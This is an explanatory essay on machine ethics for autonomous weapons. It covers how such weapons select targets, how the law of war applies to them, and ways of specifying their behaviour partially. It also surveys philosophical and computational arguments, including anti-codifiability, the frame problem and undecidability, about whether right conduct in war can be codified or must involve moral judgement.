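# Specifying machine ethics in autonomous weapons without fully codifying their behaviour

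## What does it mean to specify an autonomous weapon's decisions without coding its behaviour?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People build it, describe its targets and send it out, but nobody picks the particular radar or vehicle that it hits. Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways, and it combines computer science with moral philosophy. Applying it to weapons is difficult because war produces more situations than any designer can list. Nobody can write down the right response to each one beforehand, yet the weapon will respond somehow to whatever it encounters.

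Some authors therefore propose specifying less. Designers and commanders would fix the procedures, constraints, goals, training or operating limits, and the weapon's particular choices would follow from these. The thesis is that such a partial specification can keep a weapon's attacks within the law of war (the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, or international humanitarian law) and within tolerable moral limits, even though it does not settle in advance what the weapon will do in every case. Whether that is true depends a good deal on which of these things people fix and how much of the target selection they leave to the weapon.

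### Which weapons count

The definition above is close to one that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. Its main problem is the word "select". *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) notes that if homing munitions "select" their targets, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) distinguishes weapons that need a human for each use (in the loop), weapons that a human supervises and can always interrupt (on the loop) and weapons that select and engage targets by themselves once activated (out of the loop). It counts a sentry gun as out of the loop, even though its commander can turn it off, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself once activated.

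Governments have argued for more than ten years over how to define autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty. In a UN transcript from September 2026, the chair of the treaty's expert group explains that the current working definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. A weapon meets the definition if the user names only a class of targets and the weapon finds the individual objects within it, but not if personnel have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. A user who names only a class of targets has therefore specified a decision without making it, and the weapon still counts as autonomous.

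No treaty yet sets out what else designers must specify. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the member states did not agree to negotiate a binding one. The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states have put off deciding whether it will be binding.

### From sensor reading to strike

The decision system is the software that turns sensor data and orders into a choice to attack, hold fire or abort. Sensors register properties such as heat, shape, movement or radio emissions. The software classifies this data by comparing it with a target profile, a general description such as the infrared or radar signature of one type of vehicle. The match has a degree of certainty, which must reach a confidence threshold before the system may act on the classification. When several objects qualify, the system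 has to select among them. It may then check the proposed attack, for example whether the object is still inside the permitted area and whether anything the weapon must not hit is beside it. The process ends in release or abort. Real weapons merge some of these stages and skip others.

The Israeli Harpy is a simple case. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), the Harpy flies to an area that its operators set before launch, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals and attacks a match without human confirmation. It aborts the attack if the radar stops emitting before impact. Horowitz noted that the Harpy will destroy its target even if the radar stands on top of a school. This is not a malfunction,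 because its targeting process includes no check related to schools.

Sari, an international lawyer, considers a harder case involving the SPICE-250, a guided munition with automatic target recognition from the Israeli firm Rafael. In standard use, an operator assigns a particular target to each weapon. In this scenario, the operator instead sends it to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. It would have to recognise them by features learned from data, rank them if it found several, and track the chosen one until impact. The Harpy matches targets by the hostile signal that defines their class, whereas the SPICE-250 would rely on learned features that are only proxies, possibly poor ones, for the legally relevant features. In both cases, though, people choose the categories, the profiles and the required certainty, and the machine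 selects the individual objects.

Fielded weapons do much less selecting than the word "autonomous" suggests. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and nearly always with an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. Mines, which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons, are an exception. Sari finds no existing system that automates the whole of target selection, which in military practice runs from finding candidates through legal validation to final identification. Autonomous weapons take over the final stage, checking whether an object fits a profile. The possible counterexample that commentators cite most often is the Turkish Kargu-2, a loitering munition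 that a UN panel linked to attacks on retreating forces in Libya in 2020. But Sari points out that the panel's account does not establish that the munition developed or validated its own targets. The limits may be loosening, as the ICRC reports military interest in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and a wider range of targets. Sari's descriptions of particular weapons also rely on what manufacturers publish, so they are better evidence of what the designs permit than of how troops use them.

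### The rules the choice must satisfy

Four rules of the law of war bear most directly on a choice to attack. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and on civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to take feasible steps to keep civilian harm low. The fourth rule forbids attacks on people who are hors de combat, or out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture.

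None of these is a formula that a programmer could copy. Sari divides verification alone into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was judged. States also disagree on how sure an attacker has to be. Norway's manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not lawful, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed level of certainty, because the right level depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk of misidentification. That may well be right as law, but a decision system still needs a number, or a procedure that produces one, and someone has to supply it.

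The ICRC and Sari also disagree about when the lawfulness of a strike can be assessed. The ICRC holds that users must assess every possible strike when they activate the weapon, for the whole area and the whole time it is active. Sari replies that users cannot complete this duty at activation because there is no specific object to verify yet, so after launch the machine performs some of the activities needed to fulfil it. This reply is hard to refute for a weapon that finds its own targets. It also makes the specification more important, because the specification becomes one of the main means by which people comply with the law.

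### Full codification and five ways to fix less

Full codification would mean writing out in advance what the weapon must do in every situation it may meet. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 machines with some ethics built in, describes a practical problem with this. If the machine must follow a rule strictly, the rule has to be amended for every exception and becomes extremely long. Some philosophers hold that no finite set of mechanically applicable rules captures moral judgement, a claim known as the anti-codifiability thesis.

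A weapon's specification is partial when people have thought through and chosen only some of its possible outcomes. The software is still exact, and it produces some output for every input, including inputs that nobody imagined. People can limit what they choose in at least five ways.

| Kind of specification | What people fix in advance | What they leave to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Full codification | The response to every situation | Recognising which situation it is in |
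| Constraints | Conditions that forbid, require or permit an attack, whatever the goal | Which attack to propose, and whether the sensor data meet each condition |
| Prohibitions only | A short list of things the weapon must never attack | Recognising what is on the list, and every choice the list does not touch |
| Goals and heuristics | An aim, plus rules of thumb that give a good enough answer with limited time and information | The course of action, and the balance between competing aims |
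| A training method | Examples, labels and a way of scoring answers | The decision rule, which takes shape during training |
| Operating limits | Place, duration, target types and scale of use | Every choice inside those limits |

A prohibition is a kind of constraint, but a full set of constraints is meant to express what makes an attack lawful, including positive requirements such as a minimum certainty about the target. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed lethal action against such a set, is a well-known design. A prohibitions-only scheme covers just the clearest cases of what a weapon must spare. In practice designers will mix these kinds of specification. The Harpy already combines an operating limit (the search area) with a target profile and a single condition for aborting.

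Tolmeijer and colleagues use an older classification from machine ethics, by Allen, Smit and Wallach, that sorts such designs into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. In a top-down approach, people translate existing knowledge, such as a legal rule or a moral theory, into a form the machine can apply. The behaviour is predictable, but the translation can lose or distort the original. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns how to act from examples that people have labelled. It may learn the wrong rule, or fail on cases unlike its training data. Hybrid approaches combine the two, for instance by using a learned classifier to recognise objects and hand-written rules to govern what the machine may do next.

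Constraints and prohibitions are top-down, and a training method is bottom-up. Goals and heuristics usually start top-down. Designers choose an aim, then add shortcuts because, according to the survey, computing the consequences of every option can take too long. Operating limits fit the scheme poorly because they govern the mission, and a commander can impose them on a weapon with no ethics in its software.

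### The truck and the crew

Suppose a commander gives a loitering munition two hours to find and attack armoured vehicles in a marked area. It finds one that fits its target profile, but a truck bearing a red cross is beside it, well within reach of the blast. The armoured vehicle's crew has climbed out, and two of them have raised their arms. They may be surrendering or waving to the truck.

Under the law, the vehicle in this scene remains a military objective even if its crew has given up. The truck is protected if it is doing medical work, and the crew is protected if it is surrendering. Combatants who only appear about to surrender are still lawful targets, so whether to spare them is a moral question. Horowitz remarks that a human soldier might spare them out of empathy, while a robot would follow its order and kill them. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether to require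 only the legal minimum or something more merciful.

Fully codifying the weapon's behaviour would require an entry for this exact scene, another for the same scene with the truck further away, and another for the scene where only one person has raised their arms.

Once the facts are established, constraints would determine whether an attack is allowed. They would rule out attacking people who are surrendering or doing excessive harm to the truck, but they would not determine whether raised arms amount to surrender. Suppose the designers set the confidence threshold at 90 per cent for every classification. That is cautious when the munition is classifying an object as an armoured vehicle, but when it is classifying the crew as surrendering, the same threshold lets it strike people who are 80 per cent likely to have given up.

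A munition given only prohibitions aborts if it recognises the red cross or the surrender, so nobody has to program a judgement about how much harm is excessive. But if mud covers the red cross and the munition misses the raised arms, the attack goes ahead as ordered. Sari discusses a related option, a weapon that disengages as soon as it detects any risk to civilians. Sari expects this to require less advanced technology but to severely limit the weapon's military use.

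Goals and heuristics would give the munition an aim, such as stopping enemy armour while harming as little else as possible, and perhaps a rule of thumb, such as circling again when in doubt. It might then wait until the truck drives away. If it had little fuel left, the same aim and rule could favour an immediate strike, a result no one would have chosen for this crew.

With a training method, the developers would label many scenes "attack" or "hold fire". The system's response to a new scene would then depend on which labelled scenes it resembles in the features the system has learned to use. These may not be the features the developers had in mind. If most of the ambulances in the training data were white, the system may have learned to spare white trucks.

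Operating limits would have had their effect before the munition found anything. The commander could have made the encounter less likely by setting a smaller area or a shorter search, or by choosing a place with no medical traffic. But the armoured vehicle is of the right type, inside the marked area and within the two hours, so the limits don't stop the strike.

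## Why can right conduct in war not be written out in full beforehand?

Whether the munition should strike the armoured vehicle beside the red-cross truck depends on a handful of facts, such as how close the truck is and whether the crew is surrendering. Suppose a thorough designer picks out 40 features that might matter and records each one simply as present or absent. The number of possible situations is then

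2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776

or about 1.1 trillion. Someone who settled one situation every second would need roughly 35,000 years. Ten further features would multiply the work by 1,024, and many real features, such as distance or the size of a crowd, don't come in yes-or-no form anyway.

The arithmetic is correct, but it rules out only a list with a separate entry for each situation. A single rule such as "never attack when a red cross is visible" settles half of the entries at once. It is harder to establish whether right conduct has enough pattern for a manageable set of rules to settle them all. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have doubted this for quite different reasons, some stronger than others.

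### Does morality have a code?

The classic doubt that right conduct can be codified comes from the philosopher John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which attacks the view that a good person decides what to do by deduction. On this view, the person combines a universal principle ("never harm people who have surrendered") with a fact about the situation ("these people have surrendered") and deduces the answer. This works only if the person's moral outlook can be stated as a set of such principles, and McDowell thinks it implausible that any adult outlook can. He argues that however subtle the code, there would be cases "in which a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The person need not have changed their mind in such a case, because no formula could have fully captured their outlook in the first place.

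This appeals to experience, and many people will find that it matches their own. McDowell adds an argument from Wittgenstein against the assumption that consistent judgement must rest on a formula. Someone taught to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. Everything up to 1000 fitted the rule we had in mind, but it also fitted other rules. So even in arithmetic, correct behaviour never establishes that a fixed inner mechanism produces it, and we have no better reason to posit a hidden code behind good moral judgement. Arithmetic is an awkward example for anyone who builds machines, though, because addition does have a formula, and calculators apply it without trouble. The argument removes one reason to believe that a moral code must exist, but it leaves open whether there is one.

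Jonathan Dancy's particularism holds that moral thought does not depend on principles at all. It starts from the claim that what counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates this "holism of reasons" with colour. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if I believe a drug has swapped red and blue in my vision, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. In war, a rifle in someone's hands usually counts towards treating them as a fighter, but it may count for very little in a region where every shepherd carries one. If any feature can change its significance like this, a rule that gives the feature a fixed weight will sometimes mislead.

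Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, have a good reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that holism is compatible with a code as long as the changes in significance follow rules. There may be only finitely many considerations that can serve as reasons, and finitely many circumstances that cancel or enable them. One could then write those circumstances into the rule, as in "keep your promise unless what you promised was immoral, unless someone extracted it by force, and so on". Dancy's side objects that the result is no longer a reason, only a long guarantee that it contains one. That objection may matter to the theory of reasons, but a weapon's designer would welcome such a guarantee.

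Generalists also ask how anyone could judge new cases reliably if the cases had no finite pattern to grasp. People often "just see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules, and moral perception could also depend on rules. Some critics reply that we gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles, and that even a wise person's skill may fail in utterly novel circumstances. The second point matters for war, where novel circumstances are common.

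Particularists also suspect that moral words such as "cruel" or "just" are "shapeless", meaning that the actions they cover have nothing in common that can be described without moral vocabulary. If so, a programmer working only with sensor data would have no pattern to write down. The Stanford entry responds that the actions may still share a discoverable pattern even if the words' meanings don't contain one, a possibility that reflection on concepts alone can't rule out.

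But generalists often defend principles that a machine could not apply. Richard Holton's version of "lying is wrong" includes the condition that no other principle overrides it, given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong under normal conditions. Such principles survive counterexamples because somebody judges, each time, whether the conditions are normal. Brad Hooker and Samuel Scheffler, who both defend moral theory, accept the milder point that applying even a sound principle takes sensitivity, imagination and judgement. This is hard to dispute, and it is already a problem for full codification, because even if the principles exist, the instructions for applying them are incomplete.

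The strength of the anti-codifiability thesis depends on how strictly it is read. On a strict reading, it implies that no software could ever match a good person's judgement in every case, because any program, even one that learned its rules from data, is a finite set of rules applied mechanically. None of these arguments establishes so strong a claim. On a looser reading, the thesis is that people cannot state a code compact enough to write down and check. The evidence for this is much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has come close to a widely accepted definition of "morally right" in purely non-moral terms. Some authors go on to argue against autonomous weapons as such, which requires the further premise that a weapon has to make moral judgements.

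### The wording of the law

A weapon that hunts radars needs much less than an adult moral outlook, but the written law of war may not be enough for it. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that this law is far harder to follow than it looks, and describes three difficulties.

One reason is what Schieman calls heterogeneity. Legal rules differ in how general they are and in whether they require, forbid or permit something. A computer command, such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape to the right", is as concrete as a rule can be. A moral principle can be extremely abstract, and laws lie anywhere between the two. Schieman illustrates these differences with chess and household chores, but they also appear in the law of war. The ban on attacking people who are hors de combat is a flat prohibition. The duty of precautions requires positive steps without listing them. The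 rule about civilians who take a direct part in the fighting removes a protection, but only while they take part. The format "if X, do Y" suits the flat prohibition fairly well and the duty of precautions badly.

Legal rules are written in ordinary words whose meanings are unstable, a difficulty called semantic variation. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces at sea and in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses. Depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is, this rule can be very restrictive or restrict almost nothing. How people use the word "reasonable" also depends on social norms, which vary between communities. Spelling the rule out doesn't necessarily help. Schieman gives the example of telling a child "don't hit people" when the intended rule is closer to "don't hit people unless they are physically harming you", and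 finds that a fuller version introduces the phrase "strictly necessary", which is just as vague.

Global reasoning poses a difficulty because nobody can apply one law in isolation. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, and in a 1956 manual the US Army also took it to ban offering rewards for an enemy "dead or alive". A machine given only the sentence could not work out these interpretations, and the accepted reading has changed over time.

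Schieman's other example resembles the case of the truck with mud over its red cross. The first Geneva Convention uses the red cross and red crescent to mark protected medical vehicles. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when to fire) have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, including some that appeared to be giving medical care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Schieman regards these strikes as legally justifiable. This is debatable, because a vehicle is protected for its medical work, and the emblem only makes that work visible. Either way, a soldier has to reconcile the treaty, its purpose and the local order, because none of them is enough on its own to decide whether to fire.

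Schieman thinks these problems may be solvable, since humans cope with them and progress in AI has been unpredictable, but has separate doubts about systems that learn to comply from examples. Armed forces can also replace vague legal terms with precise rules. An air force could rule that "reasonable precautions" means two passes over the target and a ten-minute wait, and software could follow that exactly. But this will be less than the law requires in some cases and more in others. So a code can be written, but the legal obstacle makes it very unlikely to match the law in every case.

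### Finding out what matters

Even perfect rules would be useless to a machine that could not tell which facts about its surroundings they apply to. In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this with a story about three robots, retold in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (Klincewicz, 2015). The first, R1, has to fetch a battery from a room that contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too and destroys the robot and the battery. Engineers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its actions before it acts. The bomb goes off while R1D1 is still working out such things as whether moving the wagon will change the colour of the walls. The next robot, R2D1, can also sort relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still identifying the irrelevant ones.

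This is the philosophical form of the frame problem, which is how to find what is relevant without first going through everything that isn't. Klincewicz applies it to weapons as a dilemma. A weapon that examined every possible lethal consequence of an attack would sit idle like R1D1, but one that didn't would be as rash as R1. The machine also faces a representation problem, since it must first turn sensor data into a description that contains things like "hospital" and "convoy". In Dennett's story the wagon and the room are already labelled. Klincewicz finds the same shortcut in one of Arkin's scenarios for the ethical governor, in which an aircraft has "encountered and discriminated" an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi, and the governor then "determines" whether it may attack. The scenario is written as if the difficult problems, discriminating the convoy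 and determining whether an attack is permitted, were already solved.

Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* shows that even a very short list of rules does not avoid these problems. Its example is a robot with a single rule: do not knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to your operator. The robot refuses a direct order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to somebody else. But if the operator tells it to drive straight ahead, it drives into the tower, because it has no information that driving forward topples things. Its programmers can add that, but then it also needs information that a neighbouring tower might fall onto the red one. The operator can also lie, for instance by telling the robot that its sensor is faulty and the tower is green. A version that distrusts its operator after any improper order becomes useless as soon as an honest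 user makes a mistake. Even a perfect ethical reasoner would act wrongly on wrong inputs, and an enemy in war has much stronger motives for deception than Briggs's operator.

Later AI has weakened this obstacle considerably. Klincewicz conceded that the frame problem might trouble only machines that use symbols and explicit rules of inference, and that associative networks, or hybrids of the two, might avoid it. He also expected any solution to need enormously complex software, which would have more bugs and so give hackers more openings. A decade later, Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave language models a written version of the task. Acting as a city guide, the model receives ten facts, including that an apartment building could collapse at any moment and that a park is full of mimosa flowers. It must identify which facts affect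 the route to the library, then revise the route after news of construction work and a request to go on to a museum. Several commercial models scored consistently high over five trials each, while the open models, most of them much smaller, had varied results.

Oka's task supplied the ten facts in English, so it left out most of the representation problem. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) tested physical common sense more directly by having language models control an agent in a simulated 3D environment. It notes that models able to solve physics problems might still fail to find their way around a physical space. Newer models have since outperformed those in both studies, so neither study shows the limits of current models.

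Machines can now often pick out the relevant facts in a description, but this does little for full codification. The models rely on learned associations that nobody has written down, and people still can't spell out in advance which facts will be relevant.

### A right answer that no program can always find

The theory of computation poses a different obstacle. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) construct a case in which one of two choices is clearly right and all the information is available, yet no program can always find the right choice. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. She hands over the source code, and a robot must decide whether to release her. The robot should detain her if any input would make the software send a train into a group of workers,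 and release her otherwise.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve this for all cases. If such a program H existed, someone could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping if the answer is no. When D runs on its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong. This contradicts the assumption that H is right in all cases, so H cannot exist.

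Englert and colleagues then show that a robot that could always judge the switch software could also solve the halting problem. They construct the switch software from any program B and any input y.

1. The software receives a signal and measures its length, n.
2. It simulates the first n steps of B running on y.
3. If B stops within those n steps, the software sends the train towards the workers. If not, it sets the switch safely.

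This software is fast and never hangs. If B stops after, say, 5,000 steps, any signal of length 5,000 or more will kill the workers, but if B never stops, no signal will. The software is therefore dangerous if and only if B eventually stops on y, so a robot that always judged correctly whether such software was dangerous would solve the halting problem. In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the autopilots of some road convoys, and drones must inspect the autopilot code and use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious.

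The case is artificial, as those who devised it admit, but as a counterexample it still refutes the claim that a computer with complete information can always identify the right action. It doesn't show that ordinary targeting decisions are undecidable. The undecidability comes from having to predict how an arbitrary program will behave on infinitely many inputs, and finding out whether a truck is an ambulance doesn't require that. A shortage of time will usually be a problem before undecidability is. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) advises developers to aim for the best result possible with limited resources.

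Englert and colleagues expressly make no claim about whether humans do better. A careful reader might spot a trick in the switch software, but nobody has shown that people could do this for every possible program. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) does claim that humans have an advantage. In one example, a drone is on its way to bomb an air base when civilians gather beside the base, apparently as human shields. No checking program can guarantee that the drone will finish reconsidering, so it may strike just because it is still calculating. Passamonti holds that a human operator would always decide.

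This comparison is unconvincing. People freeze or run out of time, and Passamonti offers no evidence that they always reach a decision. The drone's problem results from a design choice. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that designers can force a system to stop after a fixed number of steps and can substitute a safe default for any output that fails a check. A drone that aborted whenever its time ran out would spare the civilians. Passamonti could fairly reply that running out of time is not a moral decision and so doesn't show that the drone is a moral agent, but the drone would still not drop the bomb.

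### What still threatens a partial specification

The counting argument doesn't apply to designers who give up on completeness, because a single constraint or operating limit covers billions of situations without anyone having to go through them individually. The number of situations becomes a problem again when someone wants to test the weapon.

McDowell's claim is harder to avoid, because a constraint is also a rule that the machine applies mechanically. If he is right, constraints will sometimes give the wrong result too. Designers who specify less can accept this and try to make the errors tolerable, for example by using constraints that can only stop an attack. Such a constraint never causes a wrongful strike, though it may still do harm, since holding fire can leave civilians undefended. Wherever a specification uses the law's words, it is also as vague as the law. A constraint against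 "excessive" harm needs a standard of excess, just as a complete code does. A list of protected emblems is easier to apply, but only because it leaves out part of what the law requires.

Recognising what a rule applies to is probably the most serious problem for partial specification. "Do not strike vehicles bearing a red cross" is a short rule, but Briggs's robot shows how much perception and inference a short rule can require. Limits on place and time mostly avoid the problem because a weapon needs only a clock and a position fix to obey them, but the commander then has to judge beforehand what the area will contain.

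Undecidability is a bigger obstacle to checking a specification than to writing one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof of Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result: no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Never attacks a marked ambulance" is such a property, so no general method can verify it for arbitrary software. Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary". Developers can choose software that always stops and accepts inputs of a fixed size, and could then in principle test every input. In practice, even a black-and-white image of 1,000 pixels has 2^1000 versions, far too many for any computer to test. Checking each output as the system produces it, and replacing bad ones with a safe default,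 is more practical. The main difficulty, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, is defining the function that does the checking. For a weapon, that function would have to tell lawful attacks from unlawful ones.

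## Must a weapon make moral judgements in order to act within moral limits?

A Harpy that breaks off its dive because a radar has gone silent makes no moral judgement. It only checks for a signal and finds none. Anyone who thinks a weapon must make moral judgements has to explain why such checks could never be enough, however many of them designers write or train into the machine.

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) made the best-known attempt to find an objection to autonomous weapons that would hold however good the technology became. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, they argue that most other objections are too weak, because they either point to faults that better engineering might remove, such as poor target recognition, or raise worries that would apply equally to driverless cars.

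### The argument from uncodifiable morality

The argument starts from the anti-codifiability thesis. John Danaher, a legal scholar who writes the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets it out in three steps.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues spend little time on the first step. They treat it as a fairly obvious fact about computers that programmers write instructions and machines carry them out. They rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

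Purves and colleagues mainly argue that morality cannot be codified. Besides McDowell and Dancy, they cite philosophers who do believe in moral principles. John Stuart Mill thought human affairs too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions. W. D. Ross held that when several duties conflict, a person can only study the situation and form a considered opinion about which matters most. Purves and colleagues don't settle on what moral judgement requires instead, which might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. They claim only that no programmed machine could have it, and that if they are right this holds "in every possible world where there are minds and morality".

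Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show how the machine will behave. To be an objection to autonomous weapons, it needs the further premise that whoever or whatever chooses whom to kill must be capable of moral judgement. Danaher traces this premise to just war theory, the tradition about when and how people may fight, which expects the actors in a war to be moral agents. A partial specification aims only to keep attacks within limits. Its defenders can therefore argue that machines might make moral judgements after all, or accept that they don't and argue that they don't need to.

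### Rules for finding rules

Danaher takes the first route. A programmer can write rules of statistical induction, which are instructions for extracting a pattern from many sample cases, and let the machine arrive at its own moral principles instead of writing them down. Danaher also mentions emulating a human brain in software, which would reproduce the brain's judgement without anyone having to state it, though this technique is in its infancy. Danaher's point is that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do tend to be disproved, so the reply doesn't require either technique to succeed. The learned associations of language models have indeed undercut Dreyfus's doubts.

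An obvious objection is that a learning algorithm is itself code. Bellaby argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them, and that the complexity of machine learning only makes them seem to make their own decisions. This is right as a description of the software. A trained image classifier is a long list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them, and it applies them as mechanically as a calculator does. If such a system judged well, there would be a finite mechanical procedure for judging well, and morality would in that sense be codifiable after all.

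Codifying how a system arrives at a response is different from codifying the responses themselves. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes the lawyer Tim McFarland, who makes this distinction for weapons. McFarland says they may have no "precise predetermined responses to every situation", but their programmers have given them "some system for developing a response".

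A programmer can, for example, write a chess program's rules for searching and scoring positions in a few pages, and these rules determine how the program will play in positions the programmer has never thought about. In machine learning, people write the training procedure and supply the examples, and training produces a decision rule that determines the system's responses. Nobody writes the rule itself, and often nobody can put it into words.

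This distinction exposes a weakness in the 2015 argument, because its two premises need different readings of "codifiable". A computer needs some finite procedure that reproduces good judgement. Only the strict reading of the anti-codifiability thesis, that no such procedure exists, rules this out, and nobody has established that reading. The better-supported reading, that people can't state such a code, doesn't rule out a machine that follows a learned rule. The conclusion could still be true if no training procedure produces good moral judgement, but showing this would require looking at what training produces.

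A year later, two of the three philosophers, Jenkins and Purves (2016), were much less worried about what machines can understand. Their paper *Robots and Respect* replies to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who doubts that a machine can appreciate morality as a domain full of meaning and context. In an endnote, they write that advances in machine learning "have rendered moot these concerns about machine 'understanding'". Their evidence is that AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go and Watson beat champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whether or not either system understood what it was doing.

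According to the note, excellent performance doesn't require understanding, which is a reason to doubt that a weapon has to make moral judgements at all. The note doesn't claim that machines can make them. But its examples are favourable, because every game of Go has a winner and every quiz question has an answer, so engineers could measure success exactly. They can measure success at recognising a tank in the same way, but not at deciding whether expected civilian harm is excessive, because people disagree about the right answer.

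### Mistakes of different kinds

If machines never make moral judgements, how much this matters depends on the mistakes that result. Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds. An empirical mistake is a failure to detect a relevant fact, as when the munition misses the red cross under the mud. A moral mistake is a wrong judgement about facts the system has detected, such as treating the harm to the truck as acceptable when it is excessive. A practical mistake is the bad execution of a sound decision, such as striking a few seconds late, when the truck has moved closer. They concede that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers do, which is also why driverless cars would be safer, but they expect moral mistakes to remain.

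Danaher uses invented figures to test whether that is enough to rule out the weapon. A human soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and often misreads the scene, and so picks a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time. A weapon with no moral judgement picks one 5 per cent of the time. On these figures, insisting on the soldier for the sake of moral judgement would mean accepting four times as many wrongful choices, which is very hard to defend.

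However, the comparison depends heavily on where the soldier and the machine are fighting. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5 in every 100 encounters require moral judgement, and that the machine gets all of these wrong and all the others right, for an error rate of 5 per cent. In a city where 40 in every 100 encounters require moral judgement, the same machine is wrong 40 per cent of the time, twice as often as the soldier if the soldier's rate stays at 20 per cent. So a weapon without moral judgement could do better than soldiers in one place and far worse in another.

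Arandjelović (2023), in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, accuses objectors to autonomous weapons of a double standard. Arandjelović argues that moral judgement is hard to codify simply because people are inconsistent. One person judges similar cases differently on different days, and different people disagree about the same case. On this view, rejecting machines because no code captures all this variation demands more of them than of humans. Arandjelović suspects that the objectors' real concern is having nobody to punish.

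The charge is fair against anyone who compares a real machine with an ideal soldier. It is weaker against McDowell, whose claim was about the steady judgement of a good person, not muddled ordinary opinion. It is also reasonable to demand more of machines, because a flaw in a decision system is present in every copy, whereas soldiers differ and a whole army seldom shares one soldier's blind spot. Arandjelović adds that human interpretation must itself be mechanical, since the brain obeys the laws of physics. That counts against the strictest form of the anti-codifiability thesis, but it does not help an engineer build a machine that interprets as well as a person.

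### Competence in the system as a whole

Perhaps the weapon itself doesn't need moral competence. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes the philosopher George Lucas, who calls morality and legality "a property, and the responsibility, of the system as a whole". The system here includes people as well as hardware and software. The essay holds that the machine parts can only malfunction or make mistakes, not commit war crimes. On this view, a Harpy that hits a radar on the roof of a school has made no moral mistake, but the people who sent it there without any check for schools may have made one.

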